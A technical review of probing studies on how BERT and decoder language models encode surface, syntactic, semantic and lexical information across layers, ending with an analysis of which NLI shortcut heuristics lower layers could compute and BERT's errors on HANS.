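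Jawahar and colleagues also tested which structure best describes the [CLS] vector. They trained a small network to reconstruct the vector from word embeddings, each combined with a vector for the word's role in the sentence, and compared several definitions of "role". In layers 1 to 4, the error was lowest when a word's role was its position, counted from the left or the right. From layer 5 upward, it was lowest when the role was the word's place in the parse tree. At layer 7, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with real parse trees and 0.0237 with random ones. The differences are tiny in the lowest layers, but the change at layer 5 supports the idea that BERT moves from word order to tree structure.

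### What each additional layer contributes

Tenney and colleagues argued against probing one layer at a time, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers. They worked mainly with the 24-layer BERT-large. Their probes received only the hidden states of the tokens inside one or two marked stretches of text.

Six of the eight tasks cover parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies, entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The other two cover finer aspects of meaning. One deals with proto-roles, which break semantic roles down into separate properties, and the other classifies relations between two expressions.

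Tenney and colleagues used two measures. The first, the "centre of gravity", comes from a probe that receives a weighted sum of all layers, h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ, where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ add up to one and γ scales the result. The probe learns the weights during training, and a high weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ · s_ℓ, is the average layer number, weighted by s_ℓ.

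The second measure is cumulative. The first probe receives only the embeddings, and each later probe also receives the next layer up, starting with layer 1. The gain Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ. The "expected layer" is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these gains, Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1. For example, suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, 90 with layer 1 added, 92 with layer 2 and 96 with layer 3. The gains are 10, 2 and 4, and the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 16, or about 1.6.

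Tenney and colleagues report the same order on both measures, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in BERT-base, with each task at roughly the same relative depth. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while semantic information was spread across the network. The mixing weights for proto-roles and relations were almost uniform.

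For many tasks, however, the two measures peaked in different layers of BERT-large, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the highest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", meaning that the probe can guess many examples from simple statistics, while the difficult ones may need much higher layers. In one dataset, the embeddings alone were enough to get 89% of part-of-speech tags right. These are shortcuts of the probe, not of a fine-tuned BERT, but they support the idea that a classifier using only the lower layers gets the easy examples right and the hard ones wrong.

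The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed this to an organization (the team) only after they had identified "toronto" as the one getting "smoked", so the semantic role came before the correct entity type.

### Where syntax is easiest to extract

A part-of-speech probe labels individual words, but syntax also includes the relations between words. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) tests whether a model's hidden states contain a whole parse tree. As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains, the distance between two words in a tree is the number of steps along the branches between them. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", "cats" and "barked" are neighbours but three steps apart in the tree, because the path runs through "chased"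 and "dog". "Dog" and "barked" are only one step apart, although four words separate them in the sentence.

The probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² between two words' transformed hidden states approximates the distance between the words in the syntax tree. An algorithm can then reconstruct the tree by connecting the closest words. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) describes a second condition, that the length of a word's transformed vector reflects the word's depth in the tree. Li, Zhu and colleagues note in *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) that the structural probe performed best on the middle layers.

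Researchers still use the method. *Derivational Probing* (2025) draws on both the structural probe and the expected layer to study how syntactic structure builds up across layers. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that such probes may rely on heuristic or statistical factors instead of abstract syntax. It tests how their predictions depend on, for example, how far apart two words are in the sentence. In many sentences, neighbouring words are also close in the syntax tree.

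Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of properties with linear probes on single layers. Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, the earliest task in Tenney and colleagues' ordering, peaked in the middle of BERT-base, at layer 6 on the Penn Treebank and layer 8 on the English Web Treebank. The exact peak means little, since layers 5 to 9 are all within 0.3 points of the best layer on both datasets.

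The two papers are compatible because a property can become extractable early and still improve slightly for several layers. On the Penn Treebank, accuracy is 90.0% for the embeddings, 95.8% at layer 2 and 97.0% at layer 6, so more than 80% of the total gain is present by layer 2. The next table covers ten of the properties that Liu and colleagues tested on BERT-base. Its last column shows how much of the improvement from the embeddings to the best layer is present by layer 4.

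| Property | Embeddings | Layer 4 | Peak (layer) | Share of gain by layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tag of a word | 82.25 | 93.38 | 93.72 (6) | 97% |
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 89.99 | 96.57 | 96.95 (6) | 95% |
| Short phrases | 69.86 | 90.64 | 92.64 (7) | 91% |
| Type of a syntactic link | 83.47 | 93.91 | 95.90 (8) | 84% |
| Type of a semantic link | 80.35 | 90.20 | 93.18 (8) | 77% |
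| Phrase three levels above a word | 46.07 | 61.17 | 66.66 (8) | 73% |
| Semantic role that a preposition marks | 42.11 | 66.23 | 79.61 (8) | 64% |
| Parts of a coordination | 16.24 | 29.39 | 43.93 (9) | 47% |
| Whether a syntactic link exists | 83.00 | 85.50 | 88.76 (9) | 43% |
| Whether a semantic link exists | 80.26 | 81.37 | 86.74 (9) | 17% |

Probes can extract labels for single words and short phrases almost fully by layer 4, whether linguists class the labels as syntactic or semantic. Semantic tags, which describe a word's meaning in context, are even slightly ahead of parts of speech. Probe results improve later for properties that depend on which words belong together, including syntactic ones. Among these, semantic links lag behind the corresponding syntactic links. Ordering the layers by type of information is therefore not entirely wrong, but the distinction between single words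 and relations fits these results better.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that the higher layers exist to represent meaning. They suggest that some semantic properties appear there because they are useful for pretraining. They found that the best layer in transformers varied but was usually near the middle.

### The reanalysis

Niu and colleagues tested the claimed order statistically. They ranked surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, then compared these ranks with the layers at which performance peaked on the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is calculated from every pair of tasks and ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no relation. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

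The layers at which individual tasks peak explain the drop. Every syntactic or semantic task peaks at a higher layer than both surface tasks. But among the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task its own layer to maximize combined accuracy, τ fell to 0.455 for all tasks and 0.049 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone.

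Niu and colleagues found mixed evidence for the pipeline order in Tenney and colleagues' results. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with that order (0.319), but the expected layer correlated very strongly (0.933). Niu and colleagues reject the expected layer as a measure, partly because it averages layer numbers, which only indicate an order.

They also point out that the expected layer can be far from the layer where a task gains most. Suppose one task gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 at layer 2, while another gains 8 at layer 1 and 2 at layer 20. Their expected layers are 1.2 and 4.8, although both tasks gain most at layer 1 and the second gains nothing near layer 5. The real data are similar by Niu and colleagues' reading, with gains peaking in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. Gains on the semantic tasks continue over more layers than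 gains on the others.

Niu and colleagues consider the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. In their view, the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

GridLoc is a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token and each layer for every sentence. It was trained on the ten SentEval tasks with 20 random seeds, and 30 rounds of training were recorded for each. The correlation with the claimed order from surface to syntax to meaning was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. GridLoc does not depend on [CLS], and for word content it put most weight on the word in question. The concentration of surface information in the lower layers is therefore not just a side effect of probing [CLS].

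The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, and for bigram shift it was 2.16 with one random seed and 0.78 with another. The preferred tokens were more stable. For tense, the probe focused on the verb or its ending at almost every layer. Researchers disagree about whether weights like GridLoc's show where information is, but GridLoc's results agree with the simpler reanalysis.

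### What still supports an order

Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers, but the expected layer still correlates strongly with the pipeline order. They also ranked the gains by size and compared the ranks with depth, which avoids the averaging. This measure correlated with the pipeline order at −0.793, and a pipeline would produce a negative value. Across eight tasks, this is reasonably good evidence that semantic tasks benefit more from the later layers, even if all tasks benefit most from the early ones.

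Another objection is that tense, subject number and object number are arguably not semantic, since English marks them in the form of a word. A reviewer raised this, and Niu and colleagues agree. Moving these three tasks to the syntactic group makes the results fit the pipeline better. τ for the eight non-surface tasks rises from 0.269 to about 0.60, and no semantic task peaks in a lower layer than a syntactic one. But only odd man out and coordination inversion remain in the semantic group, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

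Those two tasks may also peak late because they are difficult, not because they are semantic. Niu and colleagues found that a task's difficulty correlates strongly with how widely its gains are spread over the layers. Subject-verb agreement is a useful test because its difficulty varies while its linguistic category stays the same. Layer 4 is 1.3 points below the best layer when there is no interfering noun, and 22.7 points below when there is one. Distance and interference can therefore make a property appear several layers later without any change from syntax to meaning.

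The clearest evidence for a late semantic property is coreference in BERT-large. Liu and colleagues' coreference probes scored 73.8% on the model's embeddings and only 75.1% at layer 12 of 24. Accuracy then rose to 81.1% at layer 21, whereas part-of-speech accuracy peaked between layers 13 and 15. This agrees with Tenney and colleagues' order, which puts coreference last, and is hard to reconcile with semantic information being spread evenly through the network. But in BERT-base, coreference accuracy improved by only two points in total, so the pattern may depend on model size.

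Li and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary sentences through a model and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states at each layer. A new hidden state is "surprising" if it has a low probability under this distribution. They then measured how much more surprising a faulty sentence is than a matching correct one, relative to how much this difference varies across sentence pairs. This method doesn't require training a classifier on linguistic labels.

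There were three kinds of fault. A morphosyntactic fault is a wrong word form, as in "the boy eat the sandwich". A semantic fault pairs a verb with an unsuitable noun, as in "the house eats the sandwich". A commonsense fault describes something unusual but possible, such as a customer serving a waitress.

In RoBERTa, wrong word forms raised surprisal at layers 3 to 4, while most semantic faults raised it only at layer 9 or above. Commonsense faults did not raise it at any layer. Faults in one semantic test raised it early, so Li and colleagues leave open whether the true division is between syntax and semantics.

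BERT's hidden states support only half of this order. They looked unusual when a word had the wrong form, but not clearly so at any layer when the fault was semantic. On the five semantic tests, the Gaussian method picked out the faulty sentence in 53% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's own predictions for the masked word were right in 79% to 100% of pairs. The model therefore does distinguish these sentences, even though the faulty ones do not have clearly unusual hidden states.

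In the lower layers of all three models that Li and colleagues tested, surprise depended strongly on how rare a word was, and this effect weakened in higher layers. The result fits the idea that surface information comes first in the order, and obtaining it did not require a probe for word identity.

Step 1 is therefore partly right as a claim about degree. Surface properties and labels for single words are easy to extract from layers 1 to 4, while relations between distant words and some aspects of meaning are much harder. But it does not follow that these layers hold syntax and lack semantics, because some information of both kinds is hard to extract. For a bias model, whether information is local or distant may matter more than whether it is classed as surface, syntactic or semantic.

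Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) later reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models in *The Grammar of Transformers*. The review includes 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is easiest to extract, and they most commonly identify the middle layers rather than the lowest. These studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that it is found only there. Graichen and colleagues favour the view that layers change gradually and overlap in what they encode, rather than forming a strict pipeline.

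The count does not represent 56 independent confirmations, because BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results in the review's database and researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently. Still, most of these studies place the peak of syntax above the layers named in step 1, though this does not imply that those layers lack syntax.

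## Whether word-level information stays in the lower layers

Jawahar and colleagues' probes identified the words of a sentence less accurately at the top of BERT than at layer 4, so word information becomes harder to extract in the upper layers. How much harder affects where shortcuts can form. A shortcut based on particular words would have to form in the lower layers if the upper layers had lost those words, but it could form at any depth if the words remain readable at the top.

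Word-level information includes a word's identity, its grammatical form and the meaning it has regardless of context. These fade at different rates across the layers.

### How far context changes a word

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the hidden states of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog that wants bacon. The self-similarity of a word w at layer ℓ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its occurrences:

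SelfSim_ℓ(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} cos(h_j, h_k)

Here n is the number of sentences and h_j is the word's hidden state at layer ℓ in sentence j. A value of 1 means that context does not change the vector's direction.

Raw self-similarity values can mislead because the hidden states of unrelated words also point in similar directions. If random pairs of words have an average similarity of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's occurrences resemble each other less than random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words at each layer from the self-similarity values.

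The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2. Words such as "the" and "of" were among the least self-similar, although they have few meanings. The variety of a word's contexts seems to affect its self-similarity more than its number of meanings does.

In every layer of all three models, a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. A probe can still tell "dog" from "cat" as long as some direction separates them consistently, even if the occurrences of "dog" differ from one another in hundreds of other directions.

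Ethayarajh also reduced each word's hidden states to one fixed vector, their first principal component, and tested these vectors on word similarity. On the SimLex-999 benchmark, the vectors from BERT's layer 1 scored 0.315 and those from layer 12 scored 0.233, compared with 0.239 for fastText and 0.194 for GloVe, which also give each word one fixed vector. The top layer therefore still contained about as much general word meaning as vectors designed only to capture it.

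### Word meaning averaged over many sentences

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, reduced the effect of context by averaging a word's hidden states over up to 100 sentences. They did this with a separate BERT-base for each of six languages. The table shows four of their tests of the averaged vectors. The word similarity score is the correlation with human ratings, and the analogy score is the share of correct first answers. For translation, each word scores 1 if the correct translation ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, and the table shows the average.

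| Test | Embeddings | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Peak (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, English | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.459 | 0.361 | 0.390 | 0.513 (1) |
| Word similarity, Finnish | 0.445 | 0.436 | 0.421 | 0.346 | 0.286 | 0.466 (1) |
| Analogies, English | 0.220 | 0.285 | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.229 | 0.293 (2 and 4) |
| Translation, English–German | 0.310 | 0.400 | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.287 | 0.400 (3) |

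In all nine tests that compared single layers, the best layer was between 1 and 5. This is good evidence that general word meaning is easiest to extract near the bottom of BERT. But scores decline only partially in the higher layers, and on English analogies layer 12 is slightly better than the embeddings. Scores on both English tests are lowest at layer 9 and then recover a little, perhaps because the final layers have to predict words in pretraining.

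Combining layers worked better than using any single one. Averaging the embeddings and layers 1 to 6 gave a mean word-similarity score of 0.561 across four languages, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers. That gap probably exaggerates how much word-level information is lost in the upper layers, because each word in this comparison entered BERT alone. When Vulić and colleagues used 100 sentences per word, every layer from 7 to 12 scored at least 0.286 in both English and Finnish. They conclude that word meaning is concentrated in the lower layers but spread over several of them.

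A layer can also score lower in these tests without containing less information about what a word means in its sentence. Vulić and colleagues cite earlier work in which the higher layers distinguished the senses of a word more finely. A layer that separates a river bank from a savings bank may produce a worse average vector for "bank".

### What varies most in the higher layers

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, looked for whatever distinguishes sentences most, whereas most tests look for properties that researchers chose in advance. They ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT-base and used principal-component analysis to find the directions along which the resulting vectors vary most. Then they read the sentences at the two ends of each of the first five directions and looked for common features.

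They applied this method to the sentence's root, which is usually the main verb, at layers 3, 6 and 11. At layer 3, the main directions picked out sentences with common verbs such as "have", "said" and "know", which fits the idea that the lower layers encode word-level information. At layers 6 and 11, the strongest direction correlated with sentence length (−0.62 and 0.57, respectively). Other directions at layer 11 picked out short exclamations, unfinished phrases and sentences starting with "there is".

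The results for [CLS] were similar. Nikolaev and Padó used the output of an extra layer that BERT applies to [CLS] for next-sentence prediction. The main directions in this output separated headings, short conversational replies and quotations, and one of them correlated with sentence length at 0.57. Nikolaev and Padó suggest that such features help BERT predict which passage follows another, and they found little evidence of systematic distinctions in meaning.

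This result shows that surface information reaches the top of BERT, but not that it displaces meaning there. At layer 11, the strongest direction accounts for 25% of the variance. Its correlation with length is 0.57, so length explains about a third of that and would account for roughly 8% of the total variance through this direction. Information about meaning could be spread over many weaker directions, which a trained probe can combine but someone reading the extreme examples for each direction would miss. Several directions also had no obvious interpretation.

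This is consistent with the probes of Jawahar and colleagues, which predicted sentence length much less accurately at layer 12 than at layer 3. A layer can strongly separate long sentences from short ones even as their exact length becomes harder to recover.

### Word identity and word form in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested whether the pattern in BERT holds for newer models. It covered 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion weights. Most were decoders, such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, which learn to predict the next token and let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. BERT is an encoder, in which each token can also draw on later tokens.

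They trained probes to predict two properties of each word from the hidden state of its last token. The first was the word's base form (for example, "walk" for "walked"), which they use as a measure of lexical identity, and the second was its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. The table shows the linear probe's accuracy in percent on English, by relative depth.

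| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base | Base form | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | Base form | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Base form | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Base form | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base form | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

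In BERT-base, accuracy on the base form falls steadily, by 35 points from the bottom layer to the top, while accuracy on inflection stays above 93% throughout. Base forms are harder to predict because there are far more of them than inflections, and Li and Subramani note that this may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain the drop across layers, because the base forms are the same at every layer. At the last layer, the linear probe still identifies the right base form about half the time, out of a large number of candidates.

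The MLP probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths, so the decline is not just due to information taking a nonlinear form that a somewhat stronger probe could recover.

Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Selectivity for the base form was low (9 to 14 points at every depth in BERT-base), and they infer that accuracy in the early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. This doesn't weaken the evidence about shortcuts, because accuracy on the random labels also depends on recognizing words. That accuracy follows the same pattern across layers as accuracy on the base forms. It falls from about 76% at the bottom of BERT-base to 41% at the top. In Gemma 2 2B, it falls from 91% to 56% at half depth, then rises to 63%.

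In the middle layers, predicting word identity from the output of attention alone was roughly 20% to 40% accurate. Accuracy was closer to 60% to 90% with the full hidden state, which includes what the residual connections carry up from lower layers. Word identity therefore seems to persist mainly because later layers leave much of it in place.

The decline also varies by language. Averaged across models, accuracy on the base form fell from about 95% to 25% in Turkish, where words take many endings, but stayed between 60% and 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese.

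### Sentences that share words but not meaning

A probe can find word identity in a layer even if it has little influence on which sentences the layer represents as similar. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured this influence with triplets of sentences. Each triplet has an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares words with the anchor but differs in meaning. One of their examples is:

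- **Anchor:** A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake.
- **Paraphrase:** The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon.
- **Distractor:** A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake.

At every layer, they turned each sentence into one vector, either by averaging the hidden states of its tokens or by taking the last one. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and measured the distances between them. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate at layer ℓ is

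SR_ℓ = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[dist_ℓ(a, p) < min{dist_ℓ(a, d), dist_ℓ(p, d)}]

The sum runs over all triplets (a, p, d) in the dataset D, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were ordered randomly, the success rate would be one third.

To see how shared words cause a failure, suppose a layer represented each sentence only by how often each word occurs. The anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same ten words, including "a" three times, so their vectors are identical and the distance between them is 0. The paraphrase contains "a" twice and eight other words once each. Its vector has length √12, the anchor's has length 4, and their dot product is 11. The cosine similarity is therefore 11 / (4√12) ≈ 0.79, which corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.64. The triplet fails because the paraphrase is farther from the anchor than the distractor is.

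Averaging context-free word vectors fails in the same way, however good the vectors are, because word order does not affect an average. A layer can succeed only if it has added information about who holds or looks at what. For example, it would succeed on the triplet if it placed the anchor 0.30 from the paraphrase and 0.35 from the distractor, and placed the paraphrase and distractor 0.40 apart.

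Rizwan and colleagues ran this test on pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained further to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The triplets came from two datasets, SugarCrepe++ (4,752 image captions with distractors) and CounterFact (5,000 factual prompts, each with several paraphrases and distractors).

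In the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, overlap errors occurred at every depth. With averaged hidden states, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the later ones. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network, but in the second half the success rate rose faster in the tuned models. On SugarCrepe++, many triplets still failed in the top layers.

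The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this dataset may be a weak test of word overlap. In a sample triplet, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" shares three words with its paraphrase ("Justin Fleming was native to") and only two with its distractor ("Andrew Durante is originally from"), so counting shared words would give the right answer. On SugarCrepe++, the models did best when a distractor changed the main object and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation between objects.

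A second experiment measured how accurately a probe could recover each token from its own hidden state. The probe applied a learned linear map to the hidden state and compared the result with the model's input embeddings. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

The middle layers thus produced the most overlap errors even though individual words were hardest to read there. A triplet can fail even when word information is weak, because if a layer separates meanings poorly, a slight trace of the shared words can decide which sentences are closest. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on several tests of meaning also dipped in these layers, which supports this explanation. A low success rate alone therefore does not show that a layer contains a lot of lexical information.

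Shared words also affected practical uses of these representations. BERTScore rates summaries by comparing contextual token vectors. In 64% of examples, it scored a distractor full of words from the text at least as high as the correct summary. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues edited a fact in a language model and checked its answers to unrelated prompts. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts that shared wording with the edited one and 49.3% of those that did not. This modest difference is in the model's output, not just in the distances between vectors.

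### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models, including BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The improvement averaged 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

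Skean and colleagues explain this through compression. They use entropy to measure how evenly the hidden states of a text's tokens spread over different directions. The entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of the total along direction i, and it is low when a few directions dominate. In decoder models, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it was more stable. Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers discard low-level noise but keep the information tasks require.

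Rizwan and colleagues agree with Skean and colleagues that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree about the middle layers. In Rizwan and colleagues' models, the layers at 40% to 60% of the depth had low entropy, performed weakly on meaning and made the most overlap errors. The best scores usually came from the last few layers. The choice of tasks may account for part of the conflict, since Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in the middle layers for clustering or reranking, two of the three kinds of task that Skean and colleagues used. They did find one for classification, the third kind, so some disagreement remains. The two papers also tested different models, and only Skean and colleagues included BERT.

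Low entropy may be a poor sign of lost information in any case. When four directions have equal shares, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four directions. If one of them grows until it holds 97% of the total and the others hold 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. The other three directions still contain everything they did before, and a linear probe can give them more weight.

Li and Subramani found a sharp collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a few dimensions also had unusually large values. A probe still recovered 86.5% of words' base forms from the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B, compared with 69.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which compresses more gradually.

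*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2025) reports, in Li and Subramani's summary, that models such as Llama and OLMo go through a phase in their early-to-middle layers in which the hidden states vary in many dimensions, and that the change from surface to abstract features happens there. This places useful abstraction earlier than Rizwan and colleagues do, though they cite the paper as consistent with their view that representations do not change steadily from words to meaning. A model could show both this high dimensionality and the compression that Skean and colleagues describe, because the two measures differ.

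### From BERT to decoder models

In both BERT and decoders, word identity is generally easiest to extract in the layers near the bottom, remains partly extractable at the top, and fades much more than inflection. It becomes steadily harder to extract in BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 it becomes harder to extract towards the middle and then easier again. The decoder architecture alone can't explain this recovery, because GPT-2 is also a decoder and doesn't show it.

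The same relative depth can also correspond to different stages of processing in different models. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tracked the main directions of variation from layer to layer in 31 models and located the point where their path bends most sharply. On average, the bend came at 56% of the depth in encoder-based embedding models, 78% in ordinary decoder language models and 89% in decoder-based embedding models. The stability of each text's nearest neighbours also increased towards the top in the two decoder groups, but hardly changed with depth in the encoders. These geometric measurements do not identify which linguistic information changes at the bend.

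Layer 3 of BERT-base has no obvious counterpart in a decoder. BERT-base scores 77.3% on base forms at layer 3 of 12, a quarter of its depth, but only 56.4% at three quarters of its depth. Llama 3.1 8B scores 79.4% and 81.6% at the same relative depths, so a classifier that needs only word identity would do about as well on the higher layer.

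## Which shortcuts can be read from the lower layers

A probe can identify words at every depth of BERT, and most easily near the bottom. Most shortcuts require more than knowing which words occur, and whether a classifier on a low layer can detect them depends on how much more they require. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey, groups shortcuts by whether the cue is particular words, overlap between two texts, the position of the answer, or the style of writing. Grouping them by what a model has to compute is more useful for a question about layers.

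### From a single word to a whole clause

The simplest shortcuts depend on one word. The other three shortcuts in the table are the rules that HANS tests. Each requires more information about the two sentences than the one above it. A constituent is a phrase or clause that forms a complete branch of a sentence's parse tree.

| Shortcut | Rule | A pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | A negation in the hypothesis means contradiction | "The shop is closed" / "The shop is not open" |
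| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any of its complete constituents | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

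The three HANS rules are nested. Every constituent of the premise is also an unbroken string of words, and every such string uses only words from the premise. A model that follows only the overlap rule will therefore fail all three tests. McCoy and colleagues kept the tests separate by excluding subsequences from the overlap examples and constituents from the subsequence examples.

MNLI supports all three rules. In its training set, 1,274 pairs agree with the subsequence rule and 72 contradict it, while 1,004 agree with the constituent rule and 58 contradict it. Even the contradicting pairs may do little to discourage a model from using overlap. Of the 261 that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by keeping the overlap rule and adding one about negation.

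### How many layers each shortcut would need

The following estimates come from reasoning about BERT's architecture, not from an experiment. Each is a number of layers that would be enough for the cue to reach [CLS], the token whose vector a classifier usually takes as input.

A single-word cue such as "not" is available before layer 1, because the embedding identifies both the word and its sentence. One attention step can then carry the cue to [CLS] if a head gives high weight to negation words in the second sentence.

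Measuring word overlap requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise, which BERT could do in two layers. In layer 1, each hypothesis token could attend to any premise token with the same word vector, or to the separator if there is none, and would then carry a mark for "matched" or "unmatched". In layer 2, [CLS] could average these marks to get the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. A rough estimate might take only one layer, because two heads could each average the word vectors of one sentence and the feed-forward network could compare the averages.

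The subsequence rule also depends on order. Layer 1 could add to each token the identity of the word before it, layer 2 could look for the same word pairs in the premise, and layer 3 could record in [CLS] whether any pair is missing. "The actor danced" passes this check against "The doctor near the actor danced" because the premise contains both "the actor" and "actor danced". "The doctor paid the actor" fails against "The doctor was paid by the actor" because the premise does not contain "doctor paid". The check would occasionally be wrong when the pairs come from different parts of the premise.

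The constituent rule is the only one that requires something like a parse. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", but "the actor danced" is not a constituent of "The doctor near the actor danced", because "the actor" belongs to the phrase that starts with "near". Comparing neighbouring words is not enough to tell such cases apart in general. Probes recover tree structure best from BERT's middle layers, so a low layer probably lacks a reliable form of this cue. It could still provide an approximation, such as whether a comma follows the string.

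By this reasoning, layers 1 to 4 could supply every cue in the table except the last. But training doesn't necessarily lead a model to compute a cue in the earliest layer that can do so, and a model could first compute overlap in layer 8.

### BERT's errors on HANS

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached 84.1% accuracy, and then tested it on HANS. For each rule, the table shows BERT's average accuracy on the five sentence types where the rule holds and on the five where it fails.

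| Rule | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 100% | 16% |

People also find the sentences somewhat difficult, but their errors don't fit the pattern that the shortcut rules would produce. Crowd workers got 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs right, while three linguists averaged 97%.

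These results do not require BERT to recognize constituents. McCoy and colleagues also tested the Decomposable Attention model, which matches words between the two sentences but has no information about word order, so it cannot represent subsequences or constituents. It still failed all three tests, with average accuracies of 1% to 3% on examples where the rules are wrong. Word overlap alone can therefore produce nearly the whole pattern, and two layers should be enough to compute overlap.

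BERT's departures from that pattern are more informative. It was right on half the pairs in which the hypothesis repeats a clause introduced by "if", "unless" or a similar word, but its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis repeats the main clause instead. It was right on 39% of pairs such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also rejected 23% of the pairs with "and" in which the premise does entail the hypothesis, so part of its success may come from a general tendency to answer "no" to this construction.

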